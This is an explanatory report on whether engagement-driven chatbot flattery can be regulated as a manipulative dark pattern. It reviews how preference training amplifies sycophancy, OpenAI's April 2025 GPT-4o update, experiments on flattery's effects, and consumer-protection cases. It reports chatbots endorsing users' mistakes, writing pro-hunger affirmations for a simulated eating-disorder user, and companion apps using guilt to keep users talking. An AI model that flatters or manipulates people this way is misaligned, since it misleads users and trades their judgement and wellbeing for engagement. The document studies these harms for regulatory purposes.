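# Can Engagement-Driven Flattery by Chatbots Be Regulated as a Manipulative Design Practice?

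## What is engagement-driven flattery, and how does it arise?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that generate text after training on very large amounts of writing. Researchers have noticed for some years that these systems tend to side with the user by praising weak work, accepting mistaken claims and endorsing plans that a candid friend would question. They call this sycophancy, or more plainly, flattery. People often enjoy it and return to products they enjoy, so a company that earns money from use has a reason to keep it. Consumer law already restricts some designs that steer people without their noticing. Whether that law can apply to flattery depends first on what the behaviour is and how much of it a company chooses.

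### Flattery and its neighbours

Flattery is praise, agreement or validation that goes beyond what the facts support and that a chatbot gives because it pleases the user. A pleasant manner alone does not count as flattery.

Flattery differs from politeness, warmth, encouragement and honest agreement because it changes the substance of an answer to suit what the user hopes to hear. Suppose a user is planning a café with fixed costs of $400 a day and a profit of $5 on each customer, and writes that it will break even at 50 customers a day. The right figure is 80. A polite reply would be, "Thanks for sending this. I get 80 customers for the break-even point." A warm reply might begin, "It's nerve-racking to go over these numbers when your own savings are in it," and then give the same correction. An encouraging reply might be, "It's 80 rather than 50, but you've listed your costs so carefully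 that this is easy to fix." If the user had written 80, "Yes, 80 is right" would be honest agreement, even if the user hoped to hear it. A flattering reply to the original plan would be, "Fifty a day is spot on, and this is a really sharp plan."

Technical work often uses a narrower definition. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) count a reply as sycophantic when it endorses a false belief signalled in the user's message. They exclude cases where the model would give the same wrong answer to a neutral question. They also note that other researchers include emotional validation, uncritical moral approval and excessive praise of a user's work. This wider definition better fits the complaints that reach regulators, but it is harder to apply because the merit of a poem, for example, can't be checked like a factual claim.

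OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public rulebook for its models, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". On objective questions, the factual part of an answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question. On subjective ones, the model should act as a "firm sounding board" and give constructive criticism. It should also avoid white lies. If a user says he has cheated on his girlfriend, for example, the model should not assure him that she will forgive him. Another example shows how small the difference between acceptable praise and sycophancy can be. A user asks for an opinion on a haiku about fast food in a hotel room. The approved answer generously calls the poem "unique and evocative", but is acceptable because it also mentions that the lines depart from the traditional syllable count. The disapproved answer is about as kind but doesn't mention the syllable count.

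### How preference training rewards agreement

After its first round of training, a language model continues text but has no consistent way of responding to users. Developers give it one afterwards, largely through preference training, which adjusts the model towards answers that people prefer or that a second model predicts they would prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, abbreviated as RLHF in the title of Shapira and colleagues' paper.

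Training on human preferences starts with raters, who see two answers to the same message and pick the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, so that the gaps between scores predict the raters' choices as closely as possible. In the widely used Bradley–Terry version, the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Finally, the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the idealised case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is its score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores.

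Flattery can arise without anyone in this chain wanting it, because training can turn a modest preference among raters into a large change in the product. Suppose raters who must choose between a reply endorsing a user's mistake and one correcting it pick the endorsement 63% of the time. The endorsement then scores about 0.53 points higher. If the starting model endorses such mistakes in 20% of cases, and all endorsing replies have the same score, as do all correcting replies, training with β = 1 raises the rate to 30%. With β = 2, it rises to about 42%.

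Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favor agreeable answers because they can feel more supportive or save the user's face, and that raters who share a misconception will give higher scores to answers that repeat it. They also cite earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness.

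The same optimisation can also reduce flattery where corrections score higher, and it has little flattery to amplify where the starting model is already confident of the facts. To measure how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual quiz questions and added a user's wrong belief to each. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The team then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept only the top-scoring one. Generating more candidates increased flattery on the questions where scores favoured agreement and reduced it on the rest. This is good evidence that the reward scores drive the behaviour, but weaker evidence about any particular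 commercial chatbot, because companies keep their reward models private and combine them with other signals.

### Where engagement comes in

Engagement-driven flattery is flattery that a company causes, strengthens or keeps because it raises use, retention or revenue. Paid raters have no stake in whether users return, but the company's commercial interest can influence a chatbot's development at several points.

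The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers let users rate replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more flattery than independent rating does, because users will favour replies that match what they already believe. They have not tested the conjecture. A thumbs-up also measures approval rather than how much someone uses the chatbot, so a company can train on these ratings without trying to retain users and still end up with a more flattering model.

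In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to separate groups of users and compares what the groups do, which can include how much they use it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company looks at thumbs ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and "usage patterns" when it tries out a new model on a small share of users. If a company builds several candidates and releases the one people use most, it has selected for engagement at the last step, even if no engineer ever put return visits into the training reward.

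A chatbot that uses stored conversations to personalise its replies has more information both for guessing what a user would like to hear and for giving useful advice. OpenAI reported that memory had made flattery worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Revenue lies behind all of these. A subscription business needs customers to renew, and an advertising business needs users to keep looking at the screen. These incentives do not show that a given company has tuned its chatbot to flatter. In Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine, three former officials of US consumer protection agencies, ask whether companies have run A/B tests of flattering against non-flattering behaviour to measure retention or conversion to paid accounts. They also ask whether companies considered what people will pay when deciding how much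 their chatbots remember. They list the answers, which would be in internal records, among the things the public does not know.

OpenAI has disclaimed this motive. The 2025 Model Spec forbids the model to pursue "revenue or upsell" for the company. That rule governs the model's behaviour in conversation, but managers could still have picked the model for its retention figures. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) goes further and describes a commitment about OpenAI's own intentions, to optimise answers for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" leaves OpenAI to judge which time on the site is beneficial.

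### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a chatbot becoming more flattering is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained of extravagant praise, and some replies were potentially harmful. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a test in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

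OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, as a stopgap, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations within the week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, calls the withdrawn version "overly flattering or agreeable" and attributes the problem to giving short-term feedback too much weight. Among the promised repairs was a new way of using feedback that would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That is an improvement on counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but users can remain satisfied for a long time with inaccurate answers.

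In its second account, published on 2 May, OpenAI said the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had accidentally weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

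OpenAI disclosed that its automated evaluations of the model had looked good before launch, and that the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. No pre-launch evaluation measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results are good.

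OpenAI wrote both accounts and has the most to lose from them, so they are most credible where it admits things against its interest: it used user approval in training, the resulting model did well in the A/B test, and staff had some warning. Neither account gives retention or revenue as a reason for the launch. OpenAI had measures of "usage patterns" but did not publish them, and we cannot tell from the public record whether this was engagement-driven flattery or a pursuit of approval that went wrong.

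### What OpenAI asks of its models now

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced its rulebook with a version built around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should still not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage saying that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need it. The same passage warns against the opposite fault, in which a model privately decides what someone "really" wants and acts on that. OpenAI says the model should instead raise what the user may have overlooked and leave the decision with the user. New guidance also covers how past conversations and stored memories should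 inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

These rules have two limits. The first is that the 2025 version placed the rule against sycophancy at a level of authority that businesses building their own products on OpenAI's models can override with an explicit instruction. OpenAI promised not to let personalisation override rules of that kind in ChatGPT, and encouraged outside developers to do the same but did not require it. Mowshowitz found the order of authority and these promises essentially unchanged in the new text.

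The second limit is that OpenAI's models "do not yet fully reflect" the new rulebook, as the company concedes in words Constantin quotes. In March 2026 it had given reasons for such gaps, including that training can inadvertently teach behaviour the rules forbid, as happened with GPT-4o. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports complaints that ChatGPT flatters as much as ever, but a reporter got better results in five trials. Five trials are too few to settle the question.

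### The two-version example

Real companies rarely publish such figures, so an invented case with made-up numbers is useful for comparing legal rules. A company has two versions of an assistant, a plain one (A) and a more agreeable one (B). On a set of test messages that each contain a mistaken claim, A endorses the claim in 20% of cases and B in 30%. The company then randomly assigns users to A or B. On an average day, 40% of users with A come back, compared with 41% of users with B, so the company releases B.

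With a million users, a gain of one percentage point means 10,000 more people return each day. But B also endorses 100 more of every 1,000 mistaken claims that users put to it. Random assignment makes it reasonable to say that B as a whole raises return visits. It does not show that the extra agreement is the cause, since B may also be funnier or quicker. A also endorses 20% of mistaken claims, though some of those endorsements may come from ignorance rather than flattery. If both versions know the same facts, the ten-point difference between them is a cleaner measure of flattery.

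The figures don't show how B came about. Perhaps nobody ran the test with the mistaken claims, the agreeableness came from the raters' preferences, and the company saw only the return visits. The flattery would then be an unplanned by-product. Perhaps staff saw the 30%, disliked it, and kept B anyway for the extra visits, which would make the flattery a known effect left in place. Or perhaps managers had asked for a more agreeable assistant to bring people back, which would make flattery a chosen goal. By OpenAI's account, the flattery in the GPT-4o update began as a by-product, with some unease among testers, and the company withdrew the update within days of recognising the effect.

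A legal rule based only on a design's effects on consumers could treat all three histories of version B alike. A rule that requires a purpose to manipulate might cover only the company whose managers asked for the flattery. Whether it also covers the company that knew about the flattery and shipped B anyway would be disputed.

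## What does flattery do to the people who receive it?

However version B came about, a regulator would want to know how its extra agreement affects users. Researchers have looked for worse judgement, longer or compulsive use, and psychological harm. The most reliable findings come from randomised experiments, which assign people to a flattering chatbot by chance, so differences between the groups are unlikely to be due to the kind of people in them. Most of these experiments are about judgement. The evidence on compulsive use and mental illness comes mainly from users' own accounts, press reports and lawsuits.

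### Judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports three experiments, involving 2,405 people in the United States, on how flattery affects people who have quarrelled with someone. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had decided that the person asking had behaved badly, and each participant read a reply that either endorsed the behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or did not. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair matters.

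| Experiment | People | Effect of flattery on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 points | −1.45 points |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points | −1.03 points |
| Real past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points | −0.49 points |

When participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had not been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had. A warmer tone made no detectable difference to these judgements. Participants trusted a reply less when told an AI had written it, but it swayed them about as much, so labelling replies as AI-written may do little to protect people.

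Some of the gap in these figures may come from criticism lowering people's opinion of their own conduct, because participants who did not get approval got disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. For the live chats, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) deliberately asked for ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, as they explain in a preprint of the same title. Nobody outside the conversation judged who was at fault, so some participants who came away surer of themselves may have been right.

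*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one, using a second program to remove any leftover validation from the neutral chatbot's answers. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with one of the two chatbots. After one conversation, those who got flattery did not blame the other person more than those who got neutral answers, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. The *Science* paper measured different things, namely whether people felt in the right and wanted to apologise, so this result does not refute it. But it suggests that the effect of flattery could be smaller when the alternative is a neutral answer.

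Flattery also affects political opinions, at least when researchers instruct a chatbot to flatter people. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with an ordinary version, a second with a version told to affirm their views, and a third with a version told to question them. A control group talked about cats and dogs. Across the experiments, short conversations with flattering chatbots left people with more extreme views and more certainty about them. People also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

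In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated validation from one-sided facts. The one-sided facts shifted attitudes most, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. A rule aimed only at gushing praise might therefore miss what most changes people's minds. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that Rathje's team found no effect of standard models on political attitudes.

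*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) found a large effect from a chatbot that had not been instructed to agree. In the experiment, 557 people tried to work out a hidden rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers rising by two. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it and received another example from a chatbot.

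A chatbot that chooses examples to fit a user's beliefs can mislead her even if she reasons correctly. Suppose she thinks two rules are equally likely, "even numbers rising by two" and "any three even numbers". The second is true, but only one in ten random examples of it would rise by two. The chatbot offers 8-10-12 because it fits her first guess, the narrower rule. If she assumes the chatbot drew the example at random from whichever rule is true, she should now think the narrow rule ten times as likely as the broad one, or about 91% likely. Another such example makes her 99% sure of the wrong rule. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that examples selected to match a belief make the believer more confident without bringing her any closer to the truth.

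Their participants behaved much as the theory predicts. Of those using GPT-5.1 with no instructions on how to choose examples, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. Confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100 in the first group and fell by 56.8 in the second. Among those using a version told to validate people enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary version, so the choice of examples probably caused the harm. That makes the result harder to classify as flattery. Batista and Griffiths note that the model may have treated a stated guess as a request to verify it, which would be a misunderstanding rather than an attempt to please. The task was also an abstract puzzle that took most people about five minutes.

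Flattery can also leave people's mistakes uncorrected. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave novices a more or a less flattering chatbot for problem-solving tasks and quizzed them before and after. With the less flattering chatbot, the novices changed more of their wrong beliefs to correct or neutral ones.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who had 1,510 Americans make decisions in March 2026. The 30 tasks came from economics and related fields, such as dividing savings between a safe account and a fund, estimating a tax bill, or deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after a chat with an ordinary assistant, or after a chat with one told to make them feel confident in their leaning. The ordinary assistant did flatter users, in that 62%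 of the considerations it raised favoured their side.

People who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to the assistant (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average). If flattery entrenches people, they should have ended up further apart. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot's advice would move people's views further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even a slanted answer contains useful information, and that people who know chatbots flatter make allowances for it. Consistent with this, people who seldom used AI moved less towards the other side than regular users did.

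These conversations lasted at most four minutes, and someone who has just read the rules of a game has little invested in a first hunch. A person deciding whether to forgive a sister may respond to agreement differently. Still, the experiment covered a much wider range of tasks than the others, and Conlon and Schwardmann filed their plan before collecting the data.

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies arises because they make different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann show that a mildly flattering chatbot can be better than no chatbot. Most of the other experiments compare a flattering chatbot with a candid or critical one, and several find the flattering one worse. Conlon and Schwardmann's data also point that way, because their extra-flattering assistant drew people together less than the ordinary one did, although it did not push them further apart than deciding alone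 did. In the two-version example, users of B would otherwise have had A, so the relevant comparison is between more and less flattery. A company could still reply that B leaves its users better informed than having no assistant would.

### Longer and compulsive use

In several experiments, flattery made people more willing to use a chatbot again, but the researchers mostly measured intentions and choices within a session. In Cheng and colleagues' imagined disputes and live chats, flattery raised people's ratings of how likely they were to return by 13%. People also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the chatbot more. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, then choose one to keep talking to. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it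 understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

More flattery does not always attract more use. After each chat, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task, and the choice took effect for a randomly selected 1% of them. Participants rated the extra-flattering assistant less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, and slightly fewer wanted it again, though the evidence for this drop in demand is weak. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already be about as validating as users like. They also sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more flattery over time.

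These findings can be reconciled if people enjoy some validation but tire of too much. Ibrahim's participants chose between chatbots that flattered them and chatbots that didn't, while Conlon and Schwardmann's compared ordinary flattery with stronger flattery. The complaints about GPT-4o's extravagant praise in April 2025 would also fit this explanation. If so, companies have a commercial reason to keep their chatbots moderately flattering, and moderate flattery is harder for users to notice.

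Firmer evidence that a chatbot's wording can keep people talking concerns a different tactic, discouraging users from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user and end 200 conversations on each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, pressure or a hint of something worth staying for, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness service called Flourish, never did this.

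De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing, people stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages, compared with 16 seconds and 0.2 messages after a neutral farewell. The other four tactics also kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The extra activity seemed to come from curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had carried on after a manipulative reply, and in three quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, confirmed the effect of the "one more thing" message, which was just as strong after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

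So a company can change a single message and keep users chatting longer than they intended. But the delay was a minute or two, and in another experiment the neediest and most coercive replies made people more inclined to abandon the app. These replies also aren't flattery, since "I exist solely for you" pressures a user without agreeing with anything the user has said. The finding supports rules on manipulative goodbye messages much more directly than rules on flattery.

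The evidence that flattery leads to compulsive use is weaker. Shen, Huang and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit entries describing addictive chatbot use (*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, 2026). Users were absorbed in role-play, substitute relationships or endless questions, and they reported conflict with the rest of their lives and relapses after trying to stop. Because the researchers searched for posts about addiction, they cannot show how common it is, and users' explanations of their own habits do not isolate flattery as a cause. The researchers also acknowledge critics who doubt that chatbot addiction is a real condition, since few studies document serious impairment.

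A four-week randomised trial that Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran in 2025 often comes up in this debate, and *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) cites it in a discussion of flattery. Fang's team randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but did not vary flattery. People who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and dependence. However, they chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

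### Relationships and mental health

Of these studies, a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest to linking flattery itself with lasting harm. They assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, using prompts chosen because uncritical support might do damage. People with the flattering chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real-world social lives than those with the neutral one, averaging 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation, which means that a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the flattery group about 56% of the time.

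The flattered group also became relatively more inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot rather than to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Ibrahim and colleagues think that feeling understood without effort makes ordinary conversation seem like harder work. A separate experiment with 592 people gives this explanation some support. After one flattering conversation, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, and felt less need to discuss the matter further.

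Over the three weeks, flattery had no detectable effect on most other outcomes, including emotional well-being, time spent with others, intellectual humility and how well people felt others understood them. It also had no detectable effect on how far above the average person people rated themselves, although Rathje and colleagues had found an increase after a single conversation. Of the four main outcomes Ibrahim and colleagues had named in advance, only the preference for taking problems to the chatbot changed. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, where a chance finding is more likely, but the result remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

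Ibrahim and colleagues also measured effects only while people were using the chatbots or as they finished, so nobody knows whether the dissatisfaction faded a month later. The three-week trial may also have been too short for a larger effect to appear. Its chatbot kept no information from one conversation to the next, whereas commercial products increasingly store information about their users. A small average effect could matter across hundreds of millions of people, as Ibrahim and colleagues argue, but only if it lasts. Whether it would count as an injury in law is a separate question.

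Supportive chatbots also do some good. Participants in the flattering group felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful than the neutral group did. In another of Ibrahim's experiments, with 391 people, those who talked to the flattering chatbot reported much more emotional support and recognition of their strengths. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which companion chatbots eased loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. Such benefits would count against a broad ban on emotional support, but they are a weaker defence of flattery, because a chatbot can make people feel heard and still disagree with them.

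Users are divided. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions about ChatGPT and found serious concern about flattery in about 9% of them. Some people worried that constant validation encouraged users to cut off friends and relatives. Others lost motivation when they realised that the praise behind their confidence had been empty. But some valued the chatbot as an accessible form of therapy. These posts show the kinds of experience people have, but cannot establish how common those experiences are or what caused them.

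The most serious claims are that flattery feeds delusions or contributes to suicide. PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* reports a simulation by Chandra and colleagues in which agreeable chatbots made perfectly rational users confident in false beliefs. Neither restricting the chatbot to true statements nor warning the users fully solved the problem. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* gives the example of a user who thinks he has found a secret pattern in stock market data. The chatbot endorses the hunch, he returns with a bolder version, and the chatbot endorses that too. The reasoning resembles Batista and Griffiths's and shows that such a spiral could happen without any prior illness. But the simulation had no human participants, so it does not measure how often real people are affected.

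The evidence about real people includes news reports, lawsuits and collections of chat logs. These can show that a chatbot agreed with someone who was becoming ill, but they usually can't show what would have happened if it had disagreed. A randomised trial could answer that in principle, but it would be unethical to assign people at risk of psychosis or suicide to a chatbot that endorses their worst ideas.

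## Does flattery fit the idea of a dark pattern?

To act against flattery, a regulator needs a legal category that covers it as well as evidence that it can worsen people's judgement. An obvious candidate is the dark pattern, a design that deceives users or impairs their autonomy and so steers them into choices they would not otherwise make. Regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia have acted against such designs, and some researchers now count flattery among them. But the concept developed around buttons, checkboxes and cancellation pages, which look rather different from a chatbot praising a bad business plan.

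### From designers' slang to legal term

The word "pattern" in "dark pattern" came from architecture, where it meant a proven solution to a recurring problem, such as a terrace that gives people some privacy in a public place. As Dickinson (2026) recounts in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers*, interface designers borrowed the word in the 1990s for features such as checkboxes and menus. Programmers then began cataloguing "antipatterns", common solutions that cause trouble later. In 2010 Harry Brignull, a British designer, coined "dark patterns" for website designs that trick people into doing things they did not intend.

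Brignull's list grew to twelve types. Bösch and colleagues later proposed seven, and Gray and colleagues reduced the number to five in 2018: nagging (repeatedly asking for permission to send notifications), obstruction (making a subscription hard to cancel), sneaking (adding fees at the last step), interface interference (showing a countdown timer for an offer that doesn't really end) and forced action (pushing people into sharing data). Flattery is on neither Brignull's list nor Gray's. The most similar pattern is confirmshaming, a kind of interface interference in which the button for declining an offer reads something like "No thanks, I don't want to save money". Like flattery, confirmshaming works on people's self-image through wording alone, but its wording is on a button rather than in a chatbot's reply.

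Other researchers looked for what the types have in common. A 2021 paper by Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer, whose table of attributes the Dutch consumer authority reproduces (ACM, 2023), divides dark patterns into those that alter the choices available to a user and those that manipulate the information the user has. Flattery fits the second description fairly well. A would-be café owner who hears that 50 customers a day is enough has the same options as before but worse information about them.

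The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, published a staff report in 2022 called *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*. It describes dark patterns as design practices that "trick or manipulate users into making choices they would not otherwise have made" and that may cause harm. The report did not create a new offence, so the FTC must still show that a particular design is deceptive or unfair under its existing powers.

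California's privacy statute defines a dark pattern as any interface whose design has "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Savage (2025), in *"Dark Patterns" Make Their Appearance in California's New Privacy Law*, notes that the wording parallels the DETOUR Act, an earlier federal bill. The California Privacy Protection Agency told businesses in its advisory *Avoiding Dark Patterns* (2024) that dark patterns are "about effect, not intent". Many design researchers had thought intent mattered. Dickinson cites Mirnig and Tscheligi, who distinguish a dark pattern from a merely bad design by the intention to work against the user.

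The FTC staff's description covers designs that lead people to make choices they would not otherwise have made. California's definition lists "autonomy" and "decisionmaking" as alternatives to "choice", which leaves more room for a design that distorts how people think without pushing them towards a particular button. In other ways the Californian definition is narrower. It covers only a "user interface", and the statute uses it mainly to invalidate consent to data processing that a company obtained through a dark pattern. The regulations accordingly deal with things like "symmetry in choice". A business may not make the privacy-protective option slower or harder to reach than the other one, or offer "yes" and "ask me later" without a plain "no". Colorado and Connecticut also regulate dark patterns in privacy consent, according to a newsletter from the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2022).

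### What the cases have been about

The table lists some leading cases. The US cases ended in settlements, so for those the last column gives the FTC's main allegation rather than a court's finding after a full trial.

| Case | Practice | Law | Sum | What the enforcer had to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Prime, US, 2023–25 | Unclear enrolment and a slow, multi-step cancellation process | FTC Act and a federal law on online subscriptions | $2.5 billion | Sign-ups without informed consent, or no simple way to cancel |
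| Epic Games, US, 2022 | Buttons in the game Fortnite that led players, many of them children, to buy by accident | FTC Act | $245 million | Charges that customers had not authorised |
| Epic Games, US, 2022 | Chat with strangers switched on by default for children and teenagers | FTC Act and children's privacy law | $275 million, for the privacy violations | Substantial harm resulting from the default |
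| Publishers Clearing House, US, 2023 | Suggesting that a purchase was needed to enter a sweepstake or improved the odds | FTC Act | $18.5 million | A misleading impression about how to enter |
| Google, France, 2021 | One click to accept cookies, several to refuse | French data protection law | €150 million | Refusing was harder than accepting |
| Epic Games, Netherlands, 2024 | Telling children to "Get it now" and showing misleading countdown timers | Dutch law on unfair commercial practices | €1.1 million | Pressure on children to buy, or a false deadline |
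| Google, South Korea, 2022 | A sign-up page that preset "agree" to tracking and hid the other options | Personal Information Protection Act | ₩69.2 billion | No properly informed consent |
| X, EU, 2025 | Selling "verified" badges without meaningfully checking who held the account | EU rules for online platforms | €120 million, including two other breaches | Users misled about which accounts were authentic |

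Six of the eight cases involve a purchase, a consent or a cancellation, and in each of them the enforcer could point to the screen where it happened. Other well-known cases follow the same form. *The Rebound Effect*, a speech Nguyen (2024) gave as the FTC's chief technologist, summarises the agency's complaint that Credit Karma showed people false "pre-approved" credit offers, which wasted the time of those who applied. The diet company Noom agreed to pay $56 million and give $6 million in subscription credits to settle a private lawsuit. According to Loeb & Loeb, the plaintiffs complained of a trial that continued indefinitely and of having to cancel through a "virtual coach". So a conversation can be part of a dark pattern, but in Noom's case it was an obstacle to cancelling.

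The chat setting in Fortnite and the badges on X are the exceptions. Epic's default chat setting exposed children to bullying, threats and sexual harassment by other players, even if they never bought or agreed to anything. The FTC had used similar reasoning in 2011 against Frostwire, a file-sharing program whose default settings exposed users' private files. These cases help the argument about flattery because a model's tendency to agree is also a kind of default, which the company sets and most users never think about. The X case is closer still, since readers who trusted a badge ended up with a false belief and nobody had to prove that they then bought something. But a regulator can test a badge's claim once because it means the same thing on every account, whereas a chatbot's praise is different in every conversation and is sometimes deserved.

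### The argument for including flattery

The most thorough attempt to apply the concept to chatbots came in May 2026 from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit in Washington. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) took the patterns that could apply to chatbots from the many existing taxonomies and looked for examples in products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Replika. Their final list has 37 patterns, grouped into five areas.

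One area is the collection of personal data. When the researchers told Meta's chatbot that they had a secret, it promised not to tell anyone, although staff at such companies may read users' chats. Another is misleading information, such as Replika's promise of a companion that "truly cares". Under engagement, they list daily login rewards and answers that end by hinting at something interesting. A fourth area, monetisation, includes blurred "romantic" pictures that users must pay to see. They put flattery, which they call sycophancy, in the fifth area, false social and emotional connection. However, they also use it in their summary as an example of misleading information, and in a cross-reference they group it with tactics for prolonging engagement. Any of the three would be reasonable, which is part of the difficulty, because a lawyer would want to know whether the wrong lies in the false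 statement, the false friendship or the extra time spent using the chatbot.

Joshi and colleagues define sycophancy as a tendency to favour agreement over accuracy, and count it among the patterns that are new with chatbots. They accept that nobody may have intended it. But developers choose the training data, the fine-tuning goals and the standing instructions, and they can tune a model to be deferential or to keep people talking. Since some products show a given pattern and others don't, Joshi and colleagues conclude that such patterns often result from design choices. They also argue that a user who knows she is talking to a machine can still be swayed by it. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding that labelling a reply as AI-written barely reduced its influence.

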